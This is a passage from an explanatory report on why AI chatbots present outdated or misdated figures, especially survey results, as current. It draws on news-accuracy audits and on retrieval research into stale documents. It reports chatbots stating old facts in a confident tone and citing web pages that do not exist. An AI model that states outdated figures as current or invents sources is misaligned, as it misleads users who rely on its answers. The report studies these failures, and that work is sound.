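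Misattributed figures and invented sources fall under other categories, which cover pages that don't support the claim, links that have never existed, and material credited to the outlet that reprinted it. In one case, Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" for reports that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. An assistant makes much the same mistake when it credits a newspaper with a pollster's survey.

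The toolkit defines these failures and gives examples, but doesn't count them. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems, but its ratings don't separate it from invented facts or faulty logic. The 20% figure therefore can't show how often answers contain errors of time, let alone how often they misdate surveys.

Results for individual questions give a rough idea of where such errors are likely. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Like survey figures, death tolls are replaced by later counts while the old numbers stay online. However, opinion on divorce changes over years rather than days, so an assistant has much longer to find the new number, and a reader has less reason to suspect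 the old one.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

An audit that asks each question once can estimate an average error rate, but it can't show whether a particular answer would have been different the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks in which staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives mid-July as the start. Putting 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks would produce 7,700 answers if staff missed no days.

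Full Fact compared the answers with benchmark answers its own team had prepared, and scored them on five criteria, including timeliness and consistency. Timeliness covers whether an answer reflects current information and whether the model accounts for the possibility that its information is out of date. Consistency covers whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

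The report's title describes one result almost literally. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days, the year the women's team won its latest European Championship. On other days they answered 2022, the year of the team's previous European title. Both years were probably easy to find online. A one-day audit would have recorded a success or a failure depending on the day.

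The same thing could happen with surveys that researchers repeat every few years, since these also come in several editions. An assistant asked about religious belief might give figures from the latest wave one day and from the previous wave the next. This is an inference, because none of Full Fact's published criteria are specific to surveys.

Full Fact calls the results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some sometimes presented outdated information as current, such as a weekly asylum support rate that had since gone up. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, according to TRT Haber. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were correct, out of date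 or about something that hadn't happened yet.

Some chatbots also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. A similar error with a survey would be to report the views of a sample of adults in England as British or UK opinion, which misstates the population surveyed even if the date is right.

Full Fact's method would suit survey figures better than the broadcasters' method did. Preparing a benchmark answer before grading would mean looking up the newest survey and its fieldwork dates, so the graders wouldn't depend on what the chatbot cites.

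### Elections and propaganda

The highest failure rate in these audits comes from Forum AI, a start-up co-founded in 2025 by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. Its researchers put more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The share with at least one factual error was nearly 36% overall and highest for Grok, at nearly 52%.

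Forum AI published these results in May 2026. It graded the answers with its own AI model, built with input from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Automatic grading makes it practical to assess thousands of answers, but any flaw in how the model identifies bias or bad sources affects all of them. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. Until outsiders can do that, the 36% figure is more useful than the 90% figure, because factual errors are easier to check than judgements about bias.

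Forum AI reports that the most professional-looking answers, with what seemed to be the strongest citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If that holds for surveys, a percentage attributed to a well-known pollster needs as much checking as one that isn't.

Chatbots did better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For example, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected that premise. Across the whole test, they debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time.

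NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which the broadcasters' audits did not do. It counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

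The two definitions of failure differ somewhat. A page of search results passes if it includes one accurate link, even if the user never clicks on it, whereas an AI answer has to challenge the claim in its own text. The test is therefore stricter on the chatbots, which makes their advantage more notable. Google, by contrast, objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that few people ask questions like these.

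Propaganda is in some ways easier for a chatbot to catch than an old survey, because fact-checkers often rebut a government's false story and a search can find the rebuttal. Nobody rebuts a correct survey from 2017 merely because it has aged, so the chatbot would have to find the newer result and recognise that it replaces the old one. The NPR test didn't examine that skill.

In one test question, the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited petition data. A petition is not a survey, but the answer shows that an assistant can trace a figure about public opinion to its source and warn the reader about it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot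 to look at the evidence a second time usually improves its answer.

### How much the rates can support

The audits produced very different percentages, partly because they counted different things.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, 2024 | A significant issue on any of seven criteria | 51% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A significant issue on any of five criteria | 45% |
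| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A significant accuracy issue, including quotations | 20% |
| Forum AI, 2026, election questions | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, 2026, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026, chatbots | No debunking of a false narrative | About a quarter |

The figures in this column come from studies that differ too much to show a trend. The fall from 51% to 45% does not measure progress, because the second study added 21 organisations and 13 languages, and the 90% does not mean that assistants got worse in 2026. An earlier study, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, classed 78% of ChatGPT-4o's answers about the 2024 British general election as correct, but cautioned that results depend on how accuracy is assessed.

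The broadcasters tested ChatGPT when its free version ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by the time the results came out in October 2025. The rates from 2024 and 2025 are therefore best treated as historical. But Full Fact still found the same type of error in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies presented outdated answers as current.

It was fair to audit free versions, because the organisers wanted to test what most people use. Paid versions may do better, but they also make citation errors. In a 2026 study by the organisation Just Facts, paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each answered 100 questions designed to get them to make false claims. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują* reports that they cited 419 sources, of which 104 were web pages that didn't exist and 77 didn't support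 the claim. Just Facts accepted only 46% of the sources as valid. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the error rate for everyday questions could be lower.

The broadcasters' studies made it easier than usual for assistants to reach relevant sources. Organisations that normally block AI companies removed the blocks for the test, and the organisers chose questions on which most participants had published something. In ordinary use, an assistant may be unable to open the best source, such as a pollster's own site. It then has to rely on other pages that repeat the figure, which are more likely to omit the fieldwork dates.

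Several of the graders also had an interest in the outcome. The broadcasters supply content that assistants use, want more control over it, and worry about losing visitors to AI answers. Canada's public broadcaster is among the media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products, but it couldn't correct for a tendency to grade all of them strictly. Forum AI benefits if people conclude that AI companies need outside evaluators. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the examples are specific enough for others to check. Naming a dead pope as the current one, for instance, is clearly an error. The graders' interests are more likely to affect borderline judgments, such as whether a missing caveat is a minor or significant issue.

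Assistants also seldom decline to answer. In the broadcasters' larger study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first BBC round. The drop is partly an improvement, because some refusals are unhelpful. But when a user asks for a survey figure, sometimes the right answer is that nobody has asked the survey question recently. An assistant that almost always answers will probably give the old percentage instead, and these audits didn't measure whether it also gives the year.

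## Old figures presented as current

A survey figure presented as current is stale if a newer comparable survey has given a different result. For example, Ruritania's 58% from 2017 is stale because the 2025 figure is 41%. If there is no newer comparable survey, a figure is stale once it is older than the rule of thumb allows.

Even without a word like "now", an answer presents a figure as current if it uses the present tense, or if it leaves out the date when the user asked about the present.

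### Two routes to a stale figure

An assistant that searches the web can give an outdated figure because the search returned only an old page, or because it returned old and new pages and the model used an old one. A better model may learn to choose the newer survey, but only if the search finds it. An assistant can also answer from memory without searching, in which case the figure is at least as old as its training data.

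The audits document several cases, though none involves a survey. In the broadcasters' 2025 study, the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu. Copilot answered that "a vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC health page from 2006. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* quotes the BBC's evaluator, who found that everything in that part of the answer described research as it stood two decades earlier.

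When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. The search may have found only an old page, or it may have found newer ones that Copilot didn't use. The citation doesn't show what else was in the results.

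ChatGPT made a different mistake when the Swedish-language service of the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked it who the pope was. It named Francis, although the page it cited correctly stated that Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The old answer therefore probably came from the model's training data.

The most recent case comes from Full Fact's daily tests in the summer of 2026, which included a question about how much money asylum seekers in Britain receive. TRT Haber reports that several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. In some answers, Gemini and Claude gave the old rate as the current one.

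A stale survey figure is harder to catch than any of these. NATO announces its new members, and a government sets a new rate from a particular day, so anyone can then show that the old number no longer applies. Pollsters rarely withdraw a figure because opinion has moved, and a reader can't tell from the page with the 58% figure that it has. The 41% figure from 2025 is on another page, perhaps from another pollster who never mentions the earlier survey. In the years between the two surveys, there was no current figure to look up.

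### Why a search returns old and new versions together

An old statement and its replacement often get nearly the same similarity score, as the two Ruritanian sentences from 2017 and 2025 do. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document that changes a limit from 30 days to 60.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) measured similarity in a small set of sentence pairs. Statements that contradicted an original fact had an average similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for statements that repeated it, so no cut-off score could remove the contradictions and keep the repetitions. *VersionRAG* (2025) found that standard retrieval led to correct answers only 58% of the time on documents that exist in several versions.

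*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of the problem, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, 96,124 in all, with a current and an outdated answer. The test's search engine held both the old and the new versions of the articles, much as the web does.

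With ordinary keyword ranking, the top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of the questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. Adding a re-ranker to an embedding search raised the rate for current passages from 73% to 78% and the rate for outdated passages from 55% to 57%, because the re-ranker was better at recognising relevant text, whether current or outdated.

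Two survey reports usually differ more than two versions of one Wikipedia article. This could make them easier to tell apart in a search, but it could also favour the old report if the user's question happens to match its wording. An old figure also has an advantage because people have had years to repeat it on other pages. A search for Ruritanian views on divorce might return four pages with 58% (the 2017 newspaper article, the 2024 country comparison and two blog posts) and one with 41%. A model could treat the four pages as independent sources that agree, although they all rely on the same interviews.

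### When the model sees only the old page

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how an outdated document affects a model that answers correctly without it. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For each case, they wrote a short document stating the old position and a matching one stating the new position.

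Twelve models first answered the medical questions without any document. They correctly answered 61% to 90% of the questions about recent reversals, compared with 88% to 100% of a separate set about reversals that had been settled for years. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the recent questions may have been harder, but the pattern is consistent with a model's memory lagging behind changes in the world.

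The researchers then added the outdated documents and calculated a poisoning rate:

poisoning rate = correct answers that the outdated document made wrong / all answers that were correct without it

In the mildest version, the document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation, and the prompt had no instruction to trust it. This overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

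These four percentages come from two small models and just over 50 questions each, so the 30% and 37% could be off by 12 or 13 points by chance. The effect of the instruction is more certain, because it made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none.

Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction in place, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama dropped 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law. The test supplied one document and no alternative, so it doesn't show how often ordinary web searches mislead GPT-5.5, but it does show that being able to answer correctly without the document offers little protection.

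When the researchers replaced each outdated medical document with its current counterpart, six open models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly. The models evidently followed whatever document they received.

That tendency probably carries over to surveys, but the percentages do not, because the poisoning rate covers only questions the model could already answer. Few models are likely to have reliably learned the latest survey figure on divorce in a particular country. Without a competing answer from training, an assistant might repeat the old percentage even more readily than these models repeated old medical advice.

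The Wikipedia test offers some support for this. With no documents, the larger Llama model declined to answer 62% of the questions, and the small Qwen model declined 97%. When the search supplied only an outdated passage, Ouyang and colleagues found that the models often gave confident wrong answers instead. An old page could likewise lead a model to answer a survey question with a precise number from 2017, when it would otherwise have given the more useful answer that it didn't know of a recent survey.

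### Why dates alone don't solve it

An obvious remedy is to give the model the document's date and today's date. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old position stopped applying. They kept the document, the question and the possible answers the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The old answer was still right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one.

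They measured how far each model adjusted:

gap = share of old answers on the earlier date − share of old answers on the later date

A model that always switched would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0. The researchers then repeated the test, this time stating when the document had stopped applying, once in a sentence and once in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
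|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models almost always applied an explicit end date correctly, but when given only the dates, they changed their answers in only six or seven of the 50 cases. Two dates aren't enough to show that a guideline has lapsed, so a model that hadn't learned about the change had no way to get the answer right.

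Models have the same problem with survey figures. A good report gives the fieldwork dates, but pollsters can't know in advance when a result will stop describing public opinion, so they don't print an end date. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to surveys only if someone supplies that date, for instance by finding the newer survey. Otherwise the model has to know how fast opinion changes on the question, which is harder than comparing two dates.

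Flagging a document as outdated may not prevent a wrong answer either. When asked to judge the status of the medical documents, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still got 35 of 53 answers wrong.

### When the model sees both old and new pages

A model is more likely to give the current figure when its search returns the newer survey as well as the old one. How much more likely depends on the model and on the other search results.

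In the Wikipedia test, the prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly when it had one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages on a similar subject. Its remaining responses were uncertain. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81% and wrong ones rose to 14%. The same change reduced Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 77% to 54%.

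The order of the passages also mattered. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the current passage came last, at 70% compared with 42% when it came first. Its answers apparently depended on a passage's position as well as its age, so two assistants with the same search results could report different surveys.

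These models date from 2024. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. They then identified the stage at which the two best models' failures arose. An error can arise before the search, if the model writes a poor query, such as one with the wrong year; during the search, if a good query returns no page with the answer; or afterwards, if the model has the evidence and still gets the answer wrong.

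To find the stage at which a model failed, the researchers checked whether the search results contained the necessary information. They then ran the model again with only the right pages. If it succeeded, they ran it once more with the right pages mixed in with the others. If it failed only on this last run, the other pages had caused the failure.

Most failures involved an error after the search. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of failures included such an error and 27.8% included an earlier one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Each model's shares add up to more than 100% because one failure can include errors at several stages.

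The balance may be different for surveys. The questions concerned facts that typically change within days or weeks, such as sports results, and new pages about these are easy to find. The newest survey on divorce might exist only as a PDF on a pollster's website, so a search could miss it more often. The question writers also revised some questions until leading models failed, so the mix of errors is more informative than the failure rate.

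Hu and colleagues then controlled which pages GPT-5.4-mini received, giving it the pages with the correct answer along with other pages of various kinds. The last column of the table gives a made-up example of what each kind might look like for a survey.

| Pages added to the correct ones | Correct answers | A survey equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | The 2025 report alone |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | The 2017 report |
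| Outdated pages, and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | A 2026 poll of Ruritanian voters only |
| The same, plus old claims with new dates and false claims | 43.1% | The 2017 figure on a page dated 2026, or an invented survey |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | These pages without the publisher's name |

Outdated pages alone lowered the model's score by only about six points. The researchers conclude that tests made up almost entirely of outdated pages, including the Wikipedia test, make the task look easier than it is, because a model can pass them by always choosing the newest document.

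That shortcut fails for surveys in at least two common situations. The newest survey may use a different question or cover a different group of people, as in the third row. An old figure may also appear on a new page, as in the fourth. Hu and colleagues created such pages by changing the dates of outdated documents to imitate publishers who recycle old news for clicks. Copying a 2017 survey into a 2026 article has the same effect, even when no one intends to deceive. The test doesn't show how much damage these pages did by themselves, because the researchers added false claims at the same time.

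Answer keys can also go out of date. In 76% of the annotation errors that Hu and colleagues found in the existing question sets, the correct answer had changed since someone wrote it down. A test of survey answers would therefore need regular updating.

### Ranking newer pages higher

Search engines can reduce the problem by ranking older documents lower. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) similarly warns that sorting by date can make results less relevant, and that a model told to favour recent text can still pick the wrong value.

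Ahmed and colleagues tried a compromise that scores each document *d* on both relevance and age:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × *r*(*d*) + 0.1 × *I*(*d*)

Here *r* is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the collection to 1 for the newest, and *I* is 1 if the document explicitly mentions that it replaces something and 0 otherwise. They tested the method on medical and legal questions with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, using one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, it reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o on legal questions, for example, the rate fell from 70% to 61%. Without dates, results ranged from four points better to slightly worse. With wrong dates, the method never selected the current document.

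Whether this would help with surveys depends on which date the formula uses. The following made-up example takes three pages about Ruritanian attitudes to divorce and assumes a similarity score for each. It leaves out *I* because survey reports seldom mention that they replace an earlier one.

| Page | Similarity | Score by page date | Score after a 2026 edit to the comparison page | Score by fieldwork date |
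|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article from 2017, with 58% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Country comparison from 2024, with 58% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Report on the 2025 survey, with 41% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The new survey's page date is only slightly later than the country comparison's, although the comparison's figure is eight years older. If the website's owner repairs a link in 2026 and the page date changes, ranking by page date will put the old figure first. Ranking by fieldwork date would still put the new survey well ahead.

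*NuggetIndex* (2026) therefore calls for a period of validity for each fact rather than a date for each document. Regulations often state such periods. *TimelyRAG* (2026), which proposes another way to rank documents by time, notes that these periods are harder to obtain where documents don't follow conventions for amendments and effective dates. Survey reports have no such conventions.

Page dates also influence the model after the search. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. An assistant that relies on dates could choose the 2024 comparison page over the original 2017 report and treat the page's figure as seven years newer than it is.

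### Whether stronger models will remove the problem

Stale figures might disappear as models improve and search the web more often. In response to Full Fact's findings, OpenAI said that it continues to reduce errors with newer models, according to TRT Haber.

The newest experiments partly support this. In tests by Hu and colleagues, web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. Outdated pages hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance far less than they had hurt that of the older models in the Wikipedia test, though the questions differed. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the large models could apply an end date when they had one, but the small models mostly could not.

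But the benefit of live search depends heavily on the search tool. GPT-5.4 reached 70% only with OpenAI's own search tool. With three others it scored between 36% and 43%, worse than its 49% without searching. The chatbots that gave the old asylum rate in 2026 were also current products from leading companies, and the new rate had been in force for more than a year.

GPT-5.4-mini did well with outdated pages when it always had the current page too, whereas GPT-5.5 did poorly on medical questions when it had only the outdated document. As models improve, they may therefore get much better at choosing between an old survey and a new one while still repeating an old survey when the search finds nothing else. Both models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones may be more cautious.

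Chris Morris of Full Fact has called on AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. For the asylum rate, that source is the British government. There is no equivalent source for public opinion, so an assistant would have to find and compare the surveys. If the latest survey was done in 2017, no search can produce a current figure, and the best answer is the 58% with its fieldwork dates and a warning that opinion may have changed.

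## Real surveys given the wrong date

A misdated figure has the wrong date or period attached to it. A stale figure misleads more the further opinion has moved since the survey, but an answer that dates Ruritania's 58% to 2024 is wrong even if opinion there never changed. Anyone who finds the fieldwork dates can prove the error.

Readers can allow for a figure's age if they know it, so a false year does more harm than a missing one. It does the most harm when someone compares two surveys. Disapproval of divorce in Ruritania fell from 58% in 2017 to 41% in 2025, about two points a year. If the first survey is misdated to 2024, disapproval appears to have fallen 17 points in one year, and a reader would look for a sudden cause, such as a scandal or a new law.

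### Where the wrong date comes from

The page date is the easiest to pick up by mistake, as when an AI answer dates the Ruritanian figure to 2024, the year of the country comparison. The Tow Center at Columbia University has tested whether AI search tools can identify an article's publication date, but even the correct publication date is the wrong date for the opinions a survey reports.

Taking a survey's date from the year in a report's title causes smaller errors. Suppose the Hentzau Foundation reprints the 58% in a yearbook called *Ruritanian Families 2018*, and an assistant writes that 58% disapproved of divorce "in 2018". The date is one year off, which matters little if opinion moves slowly but a great deal if the divorce law changed between the interviews and the yearbook.

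The error can be larger when a survey wave lasts for years. If a wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and its interviewers visited Ruritania in 2018, an answer that dates the whole wave to 2022 makes the Ruritanian result seem four years more recent than it is.

Relative dates such as "last month" have to be counted from the date of writing. The Independent's *Fact check*, a round-up from February 2026, reports that the pollster Opinium had put Keir Starmer's net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) at −46 "last month", meaning January. An assistant that read this in December 2026 and counted back from that date would place the rating in November. Some readers would notice, since Starmer had left office in July, but fewer would notice the same error in a survey about divorce. The risk is greater when a search retrieves the passage with "last month" but not the date at the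 top of the article.

An answer can also date every survey correctly and still describe a change that never happened, if it compares surveys that asked different questions. The same round-up has three measures of Starmer's standing. Ipsos asks whether people are satisfied with the prime minister, YouGov whether they have a favourable opinion of him, and Opinium whether they approve of how he is handling the job. The table gives net ratings from the two of these pollsters that The Independent also quotes on Liz Truss, who was prime minister for a few weeks in 2022.

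| Pollster | Truss, October 2022 | Starmer, January 2026 | Starmer, next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, favourability | −70 | −57 | −47 |
| Opinium, approval | −47 | −46 | −44 |

For Truss, the two questions gave results 23 points apart in the same month. Comparing Opinium's figure for her with YouGov's January figure for Starmer would make him look ten points less popular, although each pollster's own figures put her lower. Joining Ipsos's −62 for January to Opinium's −44 for February would likewise suggest an 18-point recovery in a month, whereas Opinium's own series rose by two points.

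No audit has measured how often assistants build such trends from surveys. But in the EBU study, the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine news articles published at different times into one misleading account.

### A correct subtraction for the wrong period

Sometimes an assistant calculates a figure itself and gets the period wrong. One of the questions in Full Fact's daily tests asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots' figures were correct, TRT Haber reports, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out how it had got there:

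14,526 (1 January to 1 August) − 2,316 (July) = 12,210

Both inputs were real and the subtraction is right, but the first total included 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one day in August. The correct answer is 12,210 minus the number of people who arrived on 1 August. If that number matched July's average of 75 arrivals a day, the error would be about 0.6%, though a single day can be far from the average.

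The same slip does more damage to a survey average. Suppose a Ruritanian website averages all of the year's polls on support for the government and gives each poll equal weight. By 1 August it has eight: one a month from January to June, with an average of 46%, one in July at 40%, and one that ended on 1 August at 36%. The average of all eight is 44%. An assistant that wants the figure for January to June takes out the July poll and overlooks the August one:

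(8 × 44 − 40) / 7 = 44.6

The correct figure is 46%, so the answer is 1.4 points too low. That is slightly more than the margin of error for the six polls combined, which is 1.3 points if each was a simple random sample of 1,000. As a proportion of the figure, the error is about five times the estimate for the small boats, because one extra poll among seven counts for much more than one extra day among 182. In general, if *n* polls have a true average of *m* and a stray poll at *x* gets in, then

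error = (*x* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

The error is harmless when the misdated poll happens to match the average, and worst when opinion is changing quickly. It also gets worse if the assistant assumes six polls are left and divides by six, which gives 52%.

### Why a model can misjudge today's date

A language model has no clock, but it can get the date from an instruction the developer adds to the conversation or from pages a search returns. Without these, it has only its training data, which ends at a knowledge cutoff, often many months before the user's question.

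Two answers in the EBU study show the effect. In May 2025, Gemini, answering Radio France, and ChatGPT, answering the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although he had been back in office since January. Gemini cited a White House page that had the correct information. Much of the models' training text about a second Trump term was probably written before the 2024 election, and its wording may have carried over into the answers. This explanation is an inference, because the graders judged only the finished answers.

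A model that treats 2024 as the current year could describe the 2025 Ruritanian survey as planned and therefore leave out the 41% figure. It could also calculate the date of "last month" using the wrong year, or call a seven-year-old result "recent" because it was recent when most of the model's training text was written.

### Early research on the gap

Two papers from 2024 showed that a model's knowledge can be much older than its official cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the words of each version. The month whose versions a model predicted best is its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

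Models trained on a collection called the Pile most closely matched Wikipedia as it was in March 2020, the date of the copy in the collection. The RedPajama model most closely matched versions from the middle of 2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were older versions. New collections of web pages contain many old copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. An old survey figure that many pages repeat may therefore have the same advantage in training data as in search results.

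*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the prompt, with some dated examples, improved its answers for 2022. Further training on questions with 2022 answers helped more, raising the score for that year by up to 62% relative to the model without that training. Some of the newer knowledge was therefore already in the model, but its answers did not reliably reflect it when the question gave no year.

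### What newer tests show

Developers now commonly put the date in the prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the chat templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, of openly available models. Several insert the current date and a fixed knowledge cutoff, such as June 2024 for gpt-oss and June 2025 for SmolLM3. In the Granite and Mistral templates, the date is part of a default instruction, so a developer who replaces that instruction also removes the date, perhaps without noticing.

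Researchers rarely record this date. Of 16 conference papers that ran models with such templates, none reported the date that appeared in its prompts, although 13 named the type of graphics processor. Two teams that run the same test of survey answers six months apart may give the model different dates without knowing that this affected their results.

Putting the date in the prompt also works only in part. At Stanford, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present in two ways. They asked it for the current year, and they gave it sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" to see which verb it would produce next. A model that favours "was" treats 2021 as past, and one that favours "is" or "will" does not. The year implied by the verbs is the first year *y* for which

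*p*(past tense | *y*) < *p*(present or future tense | *y*)

The researchers then changed the current year given in the prompt, testing 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. A small model they had trained with this kind of prompt stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2005, the model said 2005, but its verbs still fit 2020. Among the other models, Qwen3.5-27B did best on verbs, matching the target year 53.3% of the time, although it stated the right year every time.

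This test was much harder than ordinary use, in which an assistant has to adjust its assumed date by a year or two rather than by centuries, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested open models without web search. Still, the difference between the two measures fits the Trump answers well. A model can give today's date correctly when asked and, in the next sentence, describe last year's election or survey as still to come.

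Models also can't reliably report their own training cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that some state a cutoff that is too early while making up events from well after their training ended, and that several have more than one partial cutoff. It adds that a model with access to search may not recognise that a question depends on the date. A model could miss this in "Do Ruritanians approve of divorce?", which doesn't mention time.

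If a user looks up a poll in March and returns to the same chat in December to ask where opinion stands "now", the assistant may reuse the March result instead of searching again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with gaps between the messages and found that they often failed to account for the time that had passed when deciding whether to use a tool again.

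### Documents that show their age only by a date

The dates may be the only sign that a survey report written in the present tense is old. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test from similar documents in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, though it covers business facts rather than surveys.

The test has 568 questions about invented facts, so a model can't answer from memory. One question is what reduction in food waste a grocery company called Lee's Market achieved in the second quarter of 2024, and the answer in the correct document is 8%. To make an outdated counterpart for each correct document, the researchers chose a random date between six months and three years earlier and had a language model write a different value that would have been current on that date. The model then wrote a full email, chat or report around that value, in the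 present tense and without words such as "previously" or "archived". The date at the top was meant to be the only sign that the document was outdated.

The instructions also required the old answer to name a different period, such as the first quarter of 2023, so a careful reader could reject the old document without comparing any dates, because it covers the wrong quarter. This makes the test more relevant to misdated figures, because a model that answers a question about 2024 with the 2023 value has attached a figure to the wrong period.

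Each question came with five or ten documents. Each set of five had one correct document, one outdated, one false and two irrelevant. Each set of ten had one correct, two outdated, two false and usually five irrelevant. The table shows the share of correct answers with ordinary text generation and with the researchers' method.

| Model | Five documents, ordinary | Five documents, new method | Ten documents, ordinary | Ten documents, new method |
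|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
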